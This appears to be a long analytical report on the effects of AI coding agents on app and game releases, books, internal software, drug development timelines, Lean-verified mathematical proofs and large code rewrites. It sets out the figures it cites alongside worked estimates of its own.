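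The number of apps with an audience can rise while their share falls, so that last step is too strong. Of every 100 new iOS apps at the start of 2025, about 21 reached ten ratings. If releases doubled and the share fell to 14%, 28 of the 200 new apps would reach ten ratings. If releases rose by half and the share fell to the same 14%, the number would stay at 21. So a few more people may have found an app that suited them, though nearly all the extra apps went unused.

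Demirer and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why app use stayed flat. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish something that barely works, but developers still have to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. Or the apps may be no worse than before, but search rankings, recommendations and word of mouth can direct people to only so many of them.

The data can't separate these readings, because a good app that few people found can have as few ratings as a bad one. A store could tell them apart by featuring a random sample of new apps and checking how many people kept using them. People may also need more time to find the new apps, since the data end in early 2026, barely a year after the agents arrived.

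### Players of new Steam games

Most new games on Steam have hardly any players. VGC's *83% of Steam games released last month failed to hit 10 concurrent* (2026) reports a count by the games research firm Alinea Analytics. Of 11,127 releases in November, only 1,925 ever had ten or more people playing at once.

This count makes new games look less popular than they are because it includes demos and paid add-ons. Steam always shows zero players for an add-on, since people play it through the main game. GaugeDB's *How many players do new Steam games get?* counts only games. Of 1,471 released between 19 and 27 November, 74% never reached ten players at once in their first week. The median game peaked at three, and only 19 reached 1,000.

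Cheap games did worst, with about 86% of those under $5 staying below ten players, compared with 59% of those at $20 or more. Expensive games have usually had more development work and more marketing, so either could explain the difference.

Neither count shows whether AI-made games did worse than others. Kicevski (2026) makes this point about the 83% figure in *Steam AI Disclosures More Than Quintupled Since 2024*. Sulka Haro, who runs a game studio, provides better evidence in *Three years of AI on Steam*. He checked all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026. Among games released in the same month, those with an AI disclosure were about 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, which Haro takes to mean about 3,000 sales. The ratio had not improved in two years. This result suggests that games with AI do worse, although GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over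 53,000 games* concluded that they are just as likely to fail.

Crowding can't easily explain that gap, since both groups launched in the same store. Lower quality, weaker marketing or players' dislike of AI could explain it. The result is weak evidence about coding agents because most of the disclosures concern art.

### What solo developers earned

Mobilegamer.biz's *Are the new wave of solo AI game-makers making any money?* (November 2026) contains answers from people who had emailed the site about games they made with AI. The table gives some of these answers.

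| Game | Downloads or players | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| *38-0-0* | About 1 million | Enough to live on |
| *Tennis Tycoon* | Not given | About $3,000 in sales |
| *Calc Quest* | Over 25,000 | About $120 |
| *Dusk Climber* | 1,000 | Nothing |
| *Goblin Card RPG* | About 720 | Perhaps $50 a month |
| *Sprout* | 121 | About $6 |
| *Zen Ten Match* | 74 | About $3 |

Some had lost money. The maker of *Dusk Climber* spent $1,500 on AI tools, and *Tennis Tycoon* cost its maker, a retired tennis professional, thousands of dollars. The typical result may be somewhat better than this, because most of the games had been out for only a month or two and developers with a hit may have less reason to email a trade site.

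Two details suggest that a game's success depends partly on people discovering it. The creator of *38-0-0*, a football game that topped the UK App Store chart, also runs a marketing firm. And after Mobilegamer.biz first wrote about *Tennis Tycoon*, its daily sales rose to about five times the usual level, although the game had not changed.

Developers can advertise, but few of these games earn enough to cover the cost. The maker of another game, *Fallmatch*, spent about $500 on advertising and then saw about 1,600 installs, or roughly 30 cents per install. *Calc Quest* has earned about half a cent per player, so a developer who paid 30 cents for each such player would lose nearly all of the money.

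### Steam before the surge

Most games failed before coding agents too. PC Gamer's *More than 19,000 games launched on Steam this year* (2025) cites SteamDB figures showing that 9,327 of the 19,112 games released in 2025, or 49%, had fewer than ten reviews by late December. 80 Level's *Steam Earned $16B+ in 2025* reports a share of about 44% for games from 2024, but those games had had more time to collect reviews. November's 74% is based on simultaneous players, not reviews, so it does not show that failure has become more common.

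Revenue was also concentrated in a few games. Haro's rough estimate, based on review counts and list prices, is that the top 1% of games took about 94% of revenue and the top ten alone took 62%. In a market like this, thousands more games could come out without changing much for players or the leading studios.

But extra supply has produced more successes before. Valve's Steam Direct system, whose first full year was 2018, made it much easier to publish games on Steam. In Steamworks' *Research notes*, Valve reports that more games succeeded in 2019 than in any previous year on several measures, including how many earned at least $10,000 in their first 30 days. Valve has an interest in reassuring developers, and its store was growing, but the number of successful games still rose after publishing became easier.

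Players' spending isn't fixed either. 80 Level reports that games on Steam earned an estimated $16.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2025, compared with about $15 billion in all of 2024.

### Music and images

AI music shows how far supply can exceed use. In October 2026, the streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, with no real person listening. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI music would be well under 1% of all streams.

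The small share of listening that AI tracks get on Deezer is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems, because Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. New tracks also compete with decades of older music, so even a month of very good uploads would attract a small share of listening.

Stock images are a counterexample. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace and found that AI images displaced human-made ones, but the quality and variety of the images people bought also rose. Images may differ from games because a customer who needs a picture of a heron on a frozen canal can search for exactly that and immediately use a new image that fits, whereas people looking for a game rarely know what they want so precisely.

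### Books on Amazon

Books are the best comparison because economists have measured both the increase in releases and what readers got from it. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that average use fell but the number of modestly popular books rose.

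*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares books at the same rank over time, such as the 200th most popular new title in a category each month. It reports that, after adjusting for how long books had been out, those ranked below the top 100 were significantly more popular than before, but those in the top 100 were not.

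Reimers and Waldfogel help explain this with a simple model in which each new book is a draw from a bell curve of quality. AI increases the number of draws but lowers their average quality. Suppose releases in a category rise from 1,000 a month to 3,000, and average quality falls by half a standard deviation (the standard deviation measures how widely quality varies). The table gives the quality of books at three ranks, in standard deviations above the old average.

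| Rank among the month's books | 1,000 releases | 3,000 slightly worse releases |
|---|---|---|
| 10th best | 2.33 | 2.21 |
| 100th best | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 300th best | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The 300th-best book is clearly better, the 100th is about the same, and the 10th is slightly worse. Exceptional books are so rare that tripling the number of attempts produces few more of them if the average attempt is weaker. Similarly, a surge of game releases, mostly from beginners, could produce more decent games but no more great ones, even if there were plenty of people to play them.

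Readers did benefit, but estimates of the gain have shrunk. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel thought AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. By May, their estimate was 7% for 2025, and the latest version describes the gain as modest. According to NBER's summary, the lower average alone would have cut the surplus by 13%, but the extra books turned this into a gain of about 5%.

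AI-assisted books do worse than others largely because of who writes them. According to Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026), authors with low past sales were much more likely to use AI. The gap between how much AI books and human-written books were used also narrowed substantially between 2023 and 2025.

AI books also took sales from other books. In self-published genre fiction, books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles but only 12.1% of sales, so they sold on average about half as many copies as books with no AI text (Chakrabarty and colleagues, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, 2026). Total revenue grew far more slowly than the number of books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that some of the AI books took top positions from books without AI text, and that none disclosed their use of AI.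 It also warns that AI detectors vary sharply in accuracy, so all of these shares are uncertain.

The book results fit the view that audiences are limited, since new titles partly displaced old ones. But they also show that a large increase in mostly poor work can benefit people with unusual tastes. Demirer and colleagues looked for the same benefit in apps and did not find it.

### Software that no store counts

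Some software does not need an audience. A shop owner might have an agent write a program that matches deliveries to invoices, and use it every day without showing it to anyone. A company might build its own tool and cancel its subscription to a commercial one. Neither program would appear in an app store.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, in which 32% said their organisation had passed up at least one purchase of software, or of a software feature, because coding agents let it make its own. That is a large share for such a new practice, but an organisation counted even if it had passed up only a single feature, and the survey did not cover how much money was involved or whether the replacement worked.

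In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, about 77% of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house said they build small scripts, and 63% said they build internal tools for their team. Only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor. Most of this software seems to meet needs that no product met before, or that nobody thought worth paying to meet.

Official statistics show no move away from buying software. Malo and colleagues report that software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% of US software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%.

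But national accounts would miss most of the gain, because they value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. Suppose a company pays ten developers a total of $1.5 million a year. They build two internal tools one year and four the next year, using agents. The accounts record $1.5 million of new software in both years. If one of the tools also lets the company cancel a $50,000 subscription, its recorded spending on software falls.

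Private software, such as a tool that six people in an accounts department use, could therefore be a large benefit of AI coding that the public never sees. This would help explain how coding can improve a great deal without producing new headline outputs. The evidence shows that such software exists, but not how much it is worth.

### Whether a great product finds its own audience

One objection to this view is that outstanding products create their own demand. Few people had planned to buy a hide-and-seek game in 2026, yet *Meccha Chameleon* sold 20 million copies. Another game, *Probably Stolen*, sold 750,000 copies in five days that autumn (Carless, 2026, *How Probably Stolen traded up to 750k copies sold in 5 days*). Chatbots gained more than a billion users who already had plenty of apps. According to VGC, Alinea similarly concluded that players are still concentrating on good games,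 and that the flood of poor games is not directly taking sales from the good ones.

These examples show that a product can still become a hit in a crowded market, but not that every excellent product does, because excellent games that few people play rarely get written about. There is also evidence that players miss a lot of games they would like. *Information and the welfare benefits from differentiated products*, by Imke Reimers, Christoph Riedl and a co-author, used data on the games people owned, how long they played them and which they regretted buying. If players had known in advance how much they would enjoy each game, the benefit to them could have exceeded their total spending on games. They must have overlooked some of the games they would have preferred.

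However, limited attention mainly restricts the number of hits and has much less effect on who makes them. If there is room for 100 hits a year and agents help some developers make better games, those developers should take places from everyone else. So although scarce audiences can explain why 40% more games did not lead to 40% more hits, they can't explain why so few of the year's hits are known to depend on AI coding, unless the developers who rely on it are also worse at getting noticed. That may be true of beginners, but it is probably not true of large studios, which have marketing departments.

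The objection is weakest for consumer platforms, because their value depends on who else uses them as well as on their quality. A team that built a much better app than WhatsApp would still have to persuade whole groups of friends to switch at about the same time.

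## New drugs: how much of the path faster coding could shorten

There is demand for new drugs, but a company has to put them through years of trials before it can sell them. Faster coding can shorten only a small part of the path to market, while AI that designs molecules can shorten somewhat more of it.

### Coding agents and drug-design models

Coding agents write programs that drug researchers use, for instance to clean up experimental measurements or calculate trial results. Specialised drug-design models work directly on the biology and chemistry. They learn from data about genes, proteins and molecules, and most cannot write code.

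The specialised models are used mostly before human trials. Insilico Medicine, a biotech company, uses one system, PandaOmics, to choose the protein a drug should act on, and another, Chemistry42, to design the molecule, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including possible drugs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) describes a newer system, IsoDDE, that estimates how tightly a drug will bind to its target, so that chemists can choose which molecules are worth making. Isomorphic Labs, the DeepMind spin-off that built IsoDDE, reported in February 2026 that it was more than twice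 as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how drugs and proteins fit together.

Coding agents can help at every stage, mostly with supporting work, but this help doesn't shorten the time a patient's lungs take to recover. They can connect laboratory instruments, write the statistics for a trial, or help engineers build the next AlphaFold sooner. Companies are also starting to use AI to set up trials, find suitable patients and handle data, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

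### How long each stage takes, and how many drugs fail

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the time, cost and success rate of each stage from data for 2000 to 2018. Citeline, a company that tracks drug development, has newer success rates for human trials, based on almost 11,000 programmes between 2014 and 2023. The table combines the two.

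| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per drug, in millions | Success rate, 2000–2018 data | Success rate, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | 31 | $12 | 68% | not covered |
| Phase 1 | 17 | $7 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 27 | $21 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $89 | 66% | 55% |
| Review by the US regulator, the FDA | 16 | $3 | 88% | 92% |

The months in the table add up to 117, or just under ten years. Recent projects have been slower. The clinical part takes about seven years in the table, but Applied Clinical Trials reports that it took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that companies needed an average of 16.3 months to enrol patients in a trial, up from 14.9, and that the gaps between trials grew by three months. So drug development as a whole slowed in the year that coding agents spread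 through the software industry.

Suppose writing code and analysing data hold up a typical drug for three months before human trials and for two months in each of the three trial phases. Agents that did all this work instantly would save nine of the 117 months, or 8%.

Early laboratory work makes up a large share of what the industry spends to develop new drugs. Santoro (2026) argues in ProMarket that AI has made only the cheap end of drug development cheaper, which is true of a single drug but misleading for the industry. Only about one in twelve drugs that enter the laboratory stage reaches the market, so companies pay for early work on about twelve drugs for each one approved. That work costs $139 million per approval, nearly as much as the $154 million for Phase 3 counted the same way. Companies also spend the early money years before they can earn any of it back. When Sertkaya and colleagues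 include failures and the cost of tying up money for that long, the laboratory stage accounts for 40% of the total.

### Faster discovery compared with fewer failures

Halving the laboratory stage would save 15.6 months, or 13% of the 117 months. But the table probably leaves out much of the search for a molecule, since Santoro puts the time from choosing a target to finding a candidate at four to six years. Adding five years for that search makes the whole path almost 15 years long. Halving everything before human trials would then save 3.8 years, or 26%.

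Fewer failures would produce more drugs, but would not bring the first one any sooner. At Citeline's rates, 47 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 reach Phase 2, 13 reach Phase 3, and regulators approve 6.7. If 40% of drugs passed Phase 2 instead of 28%, regulators would approve 9.6, an increase of 43%.

If 100 drugs enter human trials every year, halving the laboratory stage brings the usual 6.7 annual approvals forward by 1.3 years, which keeps the total number of approved drugs about nine higher than it would have been. The higher Phase 2 success rate adds 2.9 approvals every year, so it matches that gain after about three years and then exceeds it. Even if faster discovery saved the full 3.8 years, the higher Phase 2 success rate would produce more additional approvals after about nine years.

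Companies could also use faster discovery to develop more drugs. If twice as many entered trials, approvals would double too, but the trials would be what the economists call the weak link. Companies would have to pay for twice as many trials and find twice as many patients, and finding patients is already getting slower.

A higher success rate does not always mean more medicines, however. A company could raise its rate by dropping its riskiest drugs before Phase 2, including a few that would have worked. Patients gain only if better drugs replace them. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* points out that companies also abandon some drugs because a rival is ahead. A better understanding of disease would not prevent that.

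### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the clearest case of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. It is intended for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. One AI tool, PandaOmics, identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and another, Chemistry42, designed a molecule to block it.

Phase 2 began in 2023. GEN's *Insilico’s AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* describes parallel studies in China and the United States. The Chinese trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites and lasted 12 weeks, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*. Patients received a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day.

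Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml). Patients on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml).

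The difference of about 119 ml is encouraging, because the disease normally makes lung capacity fall. But each group had only about 18 patients, and combining the two intervals puts the difference roughly between −11 and 248 ml, a range that just includes no effect. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea. The results on quality of life were mostly inconclusive, although patients on the 60 mg dose reported improvements in coughing. The investigators called for longer trials with more varied patients.

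Insilico then decided to skip a larger Phase 2b trial and go straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. That saved time, but the company is starting an expensive trial with little evidence that the drug works. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the trial on 7 July 2026. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 40, each treated for 52 weeks.

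The first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026. In Insilico's announcement, the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well, which means late 2029 to late 2030. Industry averages give a similar estimate of about 3.7 years: about 16 months to enroll patients, 12 months to treat the last one, and about 16 months for review.

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, also distinguishes the fast parts of the work from the slow ones. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), he says the company needs 9 to 18 months to find a drug candidate, but "after that, you’re moving with the speed of traffic".

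### Other candidates and the label "AI-designed"

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. The FDA has given it priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves it, some people will call it the first AI-designed drug on the market.

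Calling zasocitinib an AI-discovered drug would be a stretch. Nimbus Therapeutics, which developed it before selling it to Takeda, used software from Schrödinger that relies heavily on physics simulations to calculate how molecules bind. The software did not choose a new target either. Zasocitinib acts on TYK2, the same protein as Sotyktu, which has been on the US market since 2022, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Pharmaphorum's report does not mention AI.

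People use "AI-designed" and "AI-discovered" for drugs in which software did very different amounts of the work, and if any use of software counts, nearly every new drug will soon qualify. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes programmes in which AI designed the molecule, found the target, or chose which disease or group of patients to treat. Most used AI to design a molecule for a known target, and only a handful used it for both target and molecule, as Insilico did.

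Isomorphic Labs has some of the most advanced models but had not announced a human trial by mid-November 2026. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, had hoped to start trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of that year (Dastin and Sophia, 2026, *Google-backed AI drug discovery startup Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*). When the company raised $5 billion on 17 November, it was still moving its first drugs "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It dates from 2021, so even the stages before human trials can take AI specialists more than five years, though some of that time went into building the models.

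Two other companies dropped drugs in 2025. Recursion ended work on its lead AI-discovered drug after early signs that it worked did not hold up, according to Santoro. Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in August after two patients died from causes related to the treatment, IntuitionLabs reports. By December 2026, regulators had not approved any drug whose discovery or design is mainly credited to AI.

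### Success rates of AI-discovered drugs

AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, an early analysis of drugs from AI companies, found that 80–90% passed Phase 1 and about 40% passed Phase 2. Roland reports newer figures from IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, in which small companies using AI had a Phase 1 success rate of 75%, still well above that of similar companies without it. Their Phase 2 success rate was about the same as their peers', and too few of the drugs had gone through Phase 3 to analyse.

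If 75% of drugs passed Phase 1 instead of 47%, and later success rates stayed the same, approvals per hundred drugs would rise from 6.7 to 10.6, a bigger gain than from raising Phase 2 success to 40%. This estimate probably overstates what AI has achieved so far, because the 47% covers the whole industry and small companies may have a different starting rate. Roland also notes that industry-wide success rates had not changed.

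The Phase 2 results depend on very few trials. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* describes an analysis by the data company PitchBook that compares the 40% with an industry average of 29%, but notes that AI companies had completed only 10 trials. If all 10 were Phase 2 trials, four succeeded. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 28% chance of success, would do at least that well about 30% of the time.

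The choice of targets also makes the figures hard to interpret. A new molecule for a proven target should be more likely to work than one for an untested target, however it was designed. Most of the AI drugs in IQVIA's analysis had known targets, so average Phase 2 results could be slightly disappointing, unless the comparison companies chose known targets just as often. Rentosertib is a harder test because it depends on a new idea about the disease as well as a new molecule.

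### Whether software could predict which drugs work

Santoro thinks drugs fail either because the molecule is wrong or because the biological idea behind it is wrong. AI is good at the first problem because chemistry has firm rules and plenty of data. The second requires predicting whether blocking a particular protein changes the course of a disease, and the data on that are sparse and noisy. On this view, even if a model designed perfect molecules, most of them would still fail because they were designed for the wrong target.

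Hassabis is more optimistic. He founded Isomorphic Labs in the belief that people can understand and model biology at the molecular level, and the company says it will use some of its new funding to build models of disease. Dubach, in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, gives one reason this might work. IsoDDE can predict how a protein changes shape to accommodate a drug and find hidden pockets where a drug might bind, including one that took experimenters 15 years to find. Dubach thinks it is plausible that these abilities will help predict whether drugs work, but unproven.

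Zasocitinib shows that Santoro's distinction is too sharp. In a head-to-head trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for Sotyktu. Both drugs act on the same protein, so most of the improvement presumably comes from the molecule. Better chemistry can therefore make a drug work better, at least once researchers have a good target. It does not help much with a disease like Alzheimer's if they are wrong about the cause.

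Good predictions could also make trials smaller. Suppose a drug helps half of the patients with a disease and does nothing for the rest, and a model can predict which patients it will help. If a trial enrolled only those patients, the average effect would be twice as large, so the trial would need only about a quarter as many people to detect it. A trial of 320 patients could shrink to 80. It would finish enrolling sooner, but if doctors needed to know how patients were doing after a year, it would still have to follow them for a year.

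Smaller trials reveal less about safety. If a serious side effect affects one person in 200, there is a two-in-three chance that none of 80 people taking the drug would have it. Among 3,000 people, there would be about 15 cases. Companies could look for rare side effects after approval, but more patients would then take the drug before anyone knew about those effects.

Replacing trials altogether is much harder, because regulators would first need evidence that the predictions were reliable. Even an accurate model might have to predict the results of 50 Phase 2 trials before anyone trusted it, and each of those trials takes years. Researchers could test it on old trials instead, but they would have to make sure it had not learned the results from its training data.

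### Making trials faster

Companies can speed up trials without waiting for better predictions. If they halved the 16.3 months they spend enrolling patients in each of three phases, and nothing else held them up, they would save about two years, more than by halving the laboratory stage. An IQVIA executive, writing in Applied Clinical Trials, recommends involving hospitals earlier and giving them extra staff to identify patients. IQVIA sells this kind of help, but the longer enrolment times make the advice reasonable.

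The article also suggests using AI to shorten the gaps between trials, when companies decide whether to continue, prepare documents and arrange the next study. Coding agents might be most useful here, since much of this work is handling data and writing. But the gaps also depend on managers and budgets, and a company may wait months to raise money even after finishing its analysis.

Regulators increasingly support adaptive trials, which researchers can change partway through, following rules they set in advance. For example, they can drop a dose that isn't working and give new patients a better one. A single adaptive trial can sometimes replace two ordinary ones, which removes the wait between them.

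The FDA has also published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and Japan's regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer, according to Roland. These steps could help companies prepare evidence and regulators review it, but none of them lets a company use a computer's prediction in place of human trials.

Faster reviews can also save a useful amount of time. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib about six months after pharmaphorum reported that the agency had started its review, compared with an average of 16 months in figures from Sertkaya and colleagues. But regulators can't give priority to every drug without hiring more reviewers.

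These changes will take time to affect the number of new medicines. The IQVIA Institute expects companies to launch 70–80 new drugs a year worldwide over the next five years, about the same as the 79 launched in 2025. It bases this forecast on drugs already in late trials and past success rates. Companies chose the targets and designed the molecules for most of these drugs before coding agents existed, so AI can still help their trials finish sooner but can no longer change the drugs themselves.

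## Mathematics and software rewrites: results a computer can check

A drug company may wait ten years to learn whether an idea was right, while a computer can check even an enormous mathematical proof in minutes. If headline outputs are rare mainly because *verification* (establishing that a result is correct, safe or good enough) is slow, AI should have produced them first in mathematics, and it has. In the six months to November 2026, AI systems helped solve several of the field's best-known problems, including the most famous, the Riemann hypothesis.

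### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says his main reason for using Lean is its library, Mathlib. Mathlib holds a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked, so a new proof can build on it.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the writer starts from the definition that a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The two even numbers are then *r* + *r* and *s* + *s*, and the writer has to supply a whole number that gives their sum when added to itself. The writer supplies *r* + *s*, and Lean checks that (*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*) equals (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), using rules for reordering sums that are already in Mathlib. If the writer had supplied *r* + 2*s*, the two sides would not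 match and the proof would fail, even if it came with a convincing explanation.

A small program called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. A proof of a famous theorem needs far more steps, but the kernel checks each one in the same way.

Automatic checking lets a model try many times without a person judging each attempt. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, and Lean can discard the failures. If a mathematician had to spend a day checking each attempt, the same search would take about two working years. Game design is closer to the second case, because someone has to play each version to find out whether it is fun.

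Companies can also use such checks in training by rewarding a model for proofs that pass. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

Models sometimes use Lean only to check arguments they have already found. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major open problems, using tokens that would cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments first and then translated them into Lean, which confirmed the results.

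### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Some of the zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge had guided Claude for months, although he says it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

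*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading ten pages a day would need nearly 70 years to finish, but Lean's users certified the proof the next day.

They followed four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The certificate, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives the result of each:

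- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof does not exploit a bug in Lean, which has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. Several separate checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

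*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another took about 28 minutes on 80.

By coincidence, Stanford mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo announced a second proof of the hypothesis on the same day. He had written the 940-page draft without AI and had shown his work to other mathematicians months earlier. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, and Masullo considers it far from ready. Four days later, mathematicians were still working through it, even though it is less than 1/250 the length of the written versions of Alpöge's proof.

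The certificate does not explain why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians may need years to extract the main ideas. A shorter version should make this easier. Alpöge posted a 76,000-line version five days after the first, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that it also passed the checks.

### The wider record in mathematics

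The Riemann proof was one of many such results. OpenAI's models had already settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September. On 6 October, the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

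OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. A drug company could not try thousands of candidates this way, because testing even one in people costs millions of dollars.

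Many mathematicians considered the results major. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the theorems, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". It shows that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the best measure of the overall change. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then counts how many of the top 100 have been resolved. In the previous six months, 32 were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, so the recent annual rate was 16 times as high.

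Ranking problems by mentions helps avoid counting easy ones that nobody had bothered to try. It does not measure difficulty directly, and some solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance rather than from AI alone. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, single exceptions to a rule that can be found by luck, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

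These results are headline outputs because they are major scientific results, but they have not yet changed anyone's daily life. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October papers, but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas and applied them elsewhere. The mathematics therefore rebuts the claim that AI has made no major discoveries, but Piper's question about the promised medical discoveries remains open.

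Checking mathematics by computer now takes little effort, partly because AI models have learned to write the necessary code in Lean, a programming language. In September, an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The proof dates from the 1990s, so the model's contribution was the code. Buzzard had been working on a Lean version of a more modern proof. Taylor credits recent AI with making it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers.

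### Rewriting programs that already exist

Some software projects also have a clear definition of success. When programmers port a program (rewrite it in another language), the new version should do what the old one did. They can check this by giving both versions the same input and comparing the results, and by reusing many of the old tests.

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude ported Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write or carefully read.

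GitHub's project was larger and slower. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

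Even if GitHub's engineer overestimated by as much as the developers in METR's first trial, the rewrite would have taken a team at least eight months without AI, so AI more than doubled the speed with fewer people. That seems to be more than professionals typically gain. However, failed rewrites are less likely to be written about, so these two cases are better evidence of what AI can do than of how much it usually helps.

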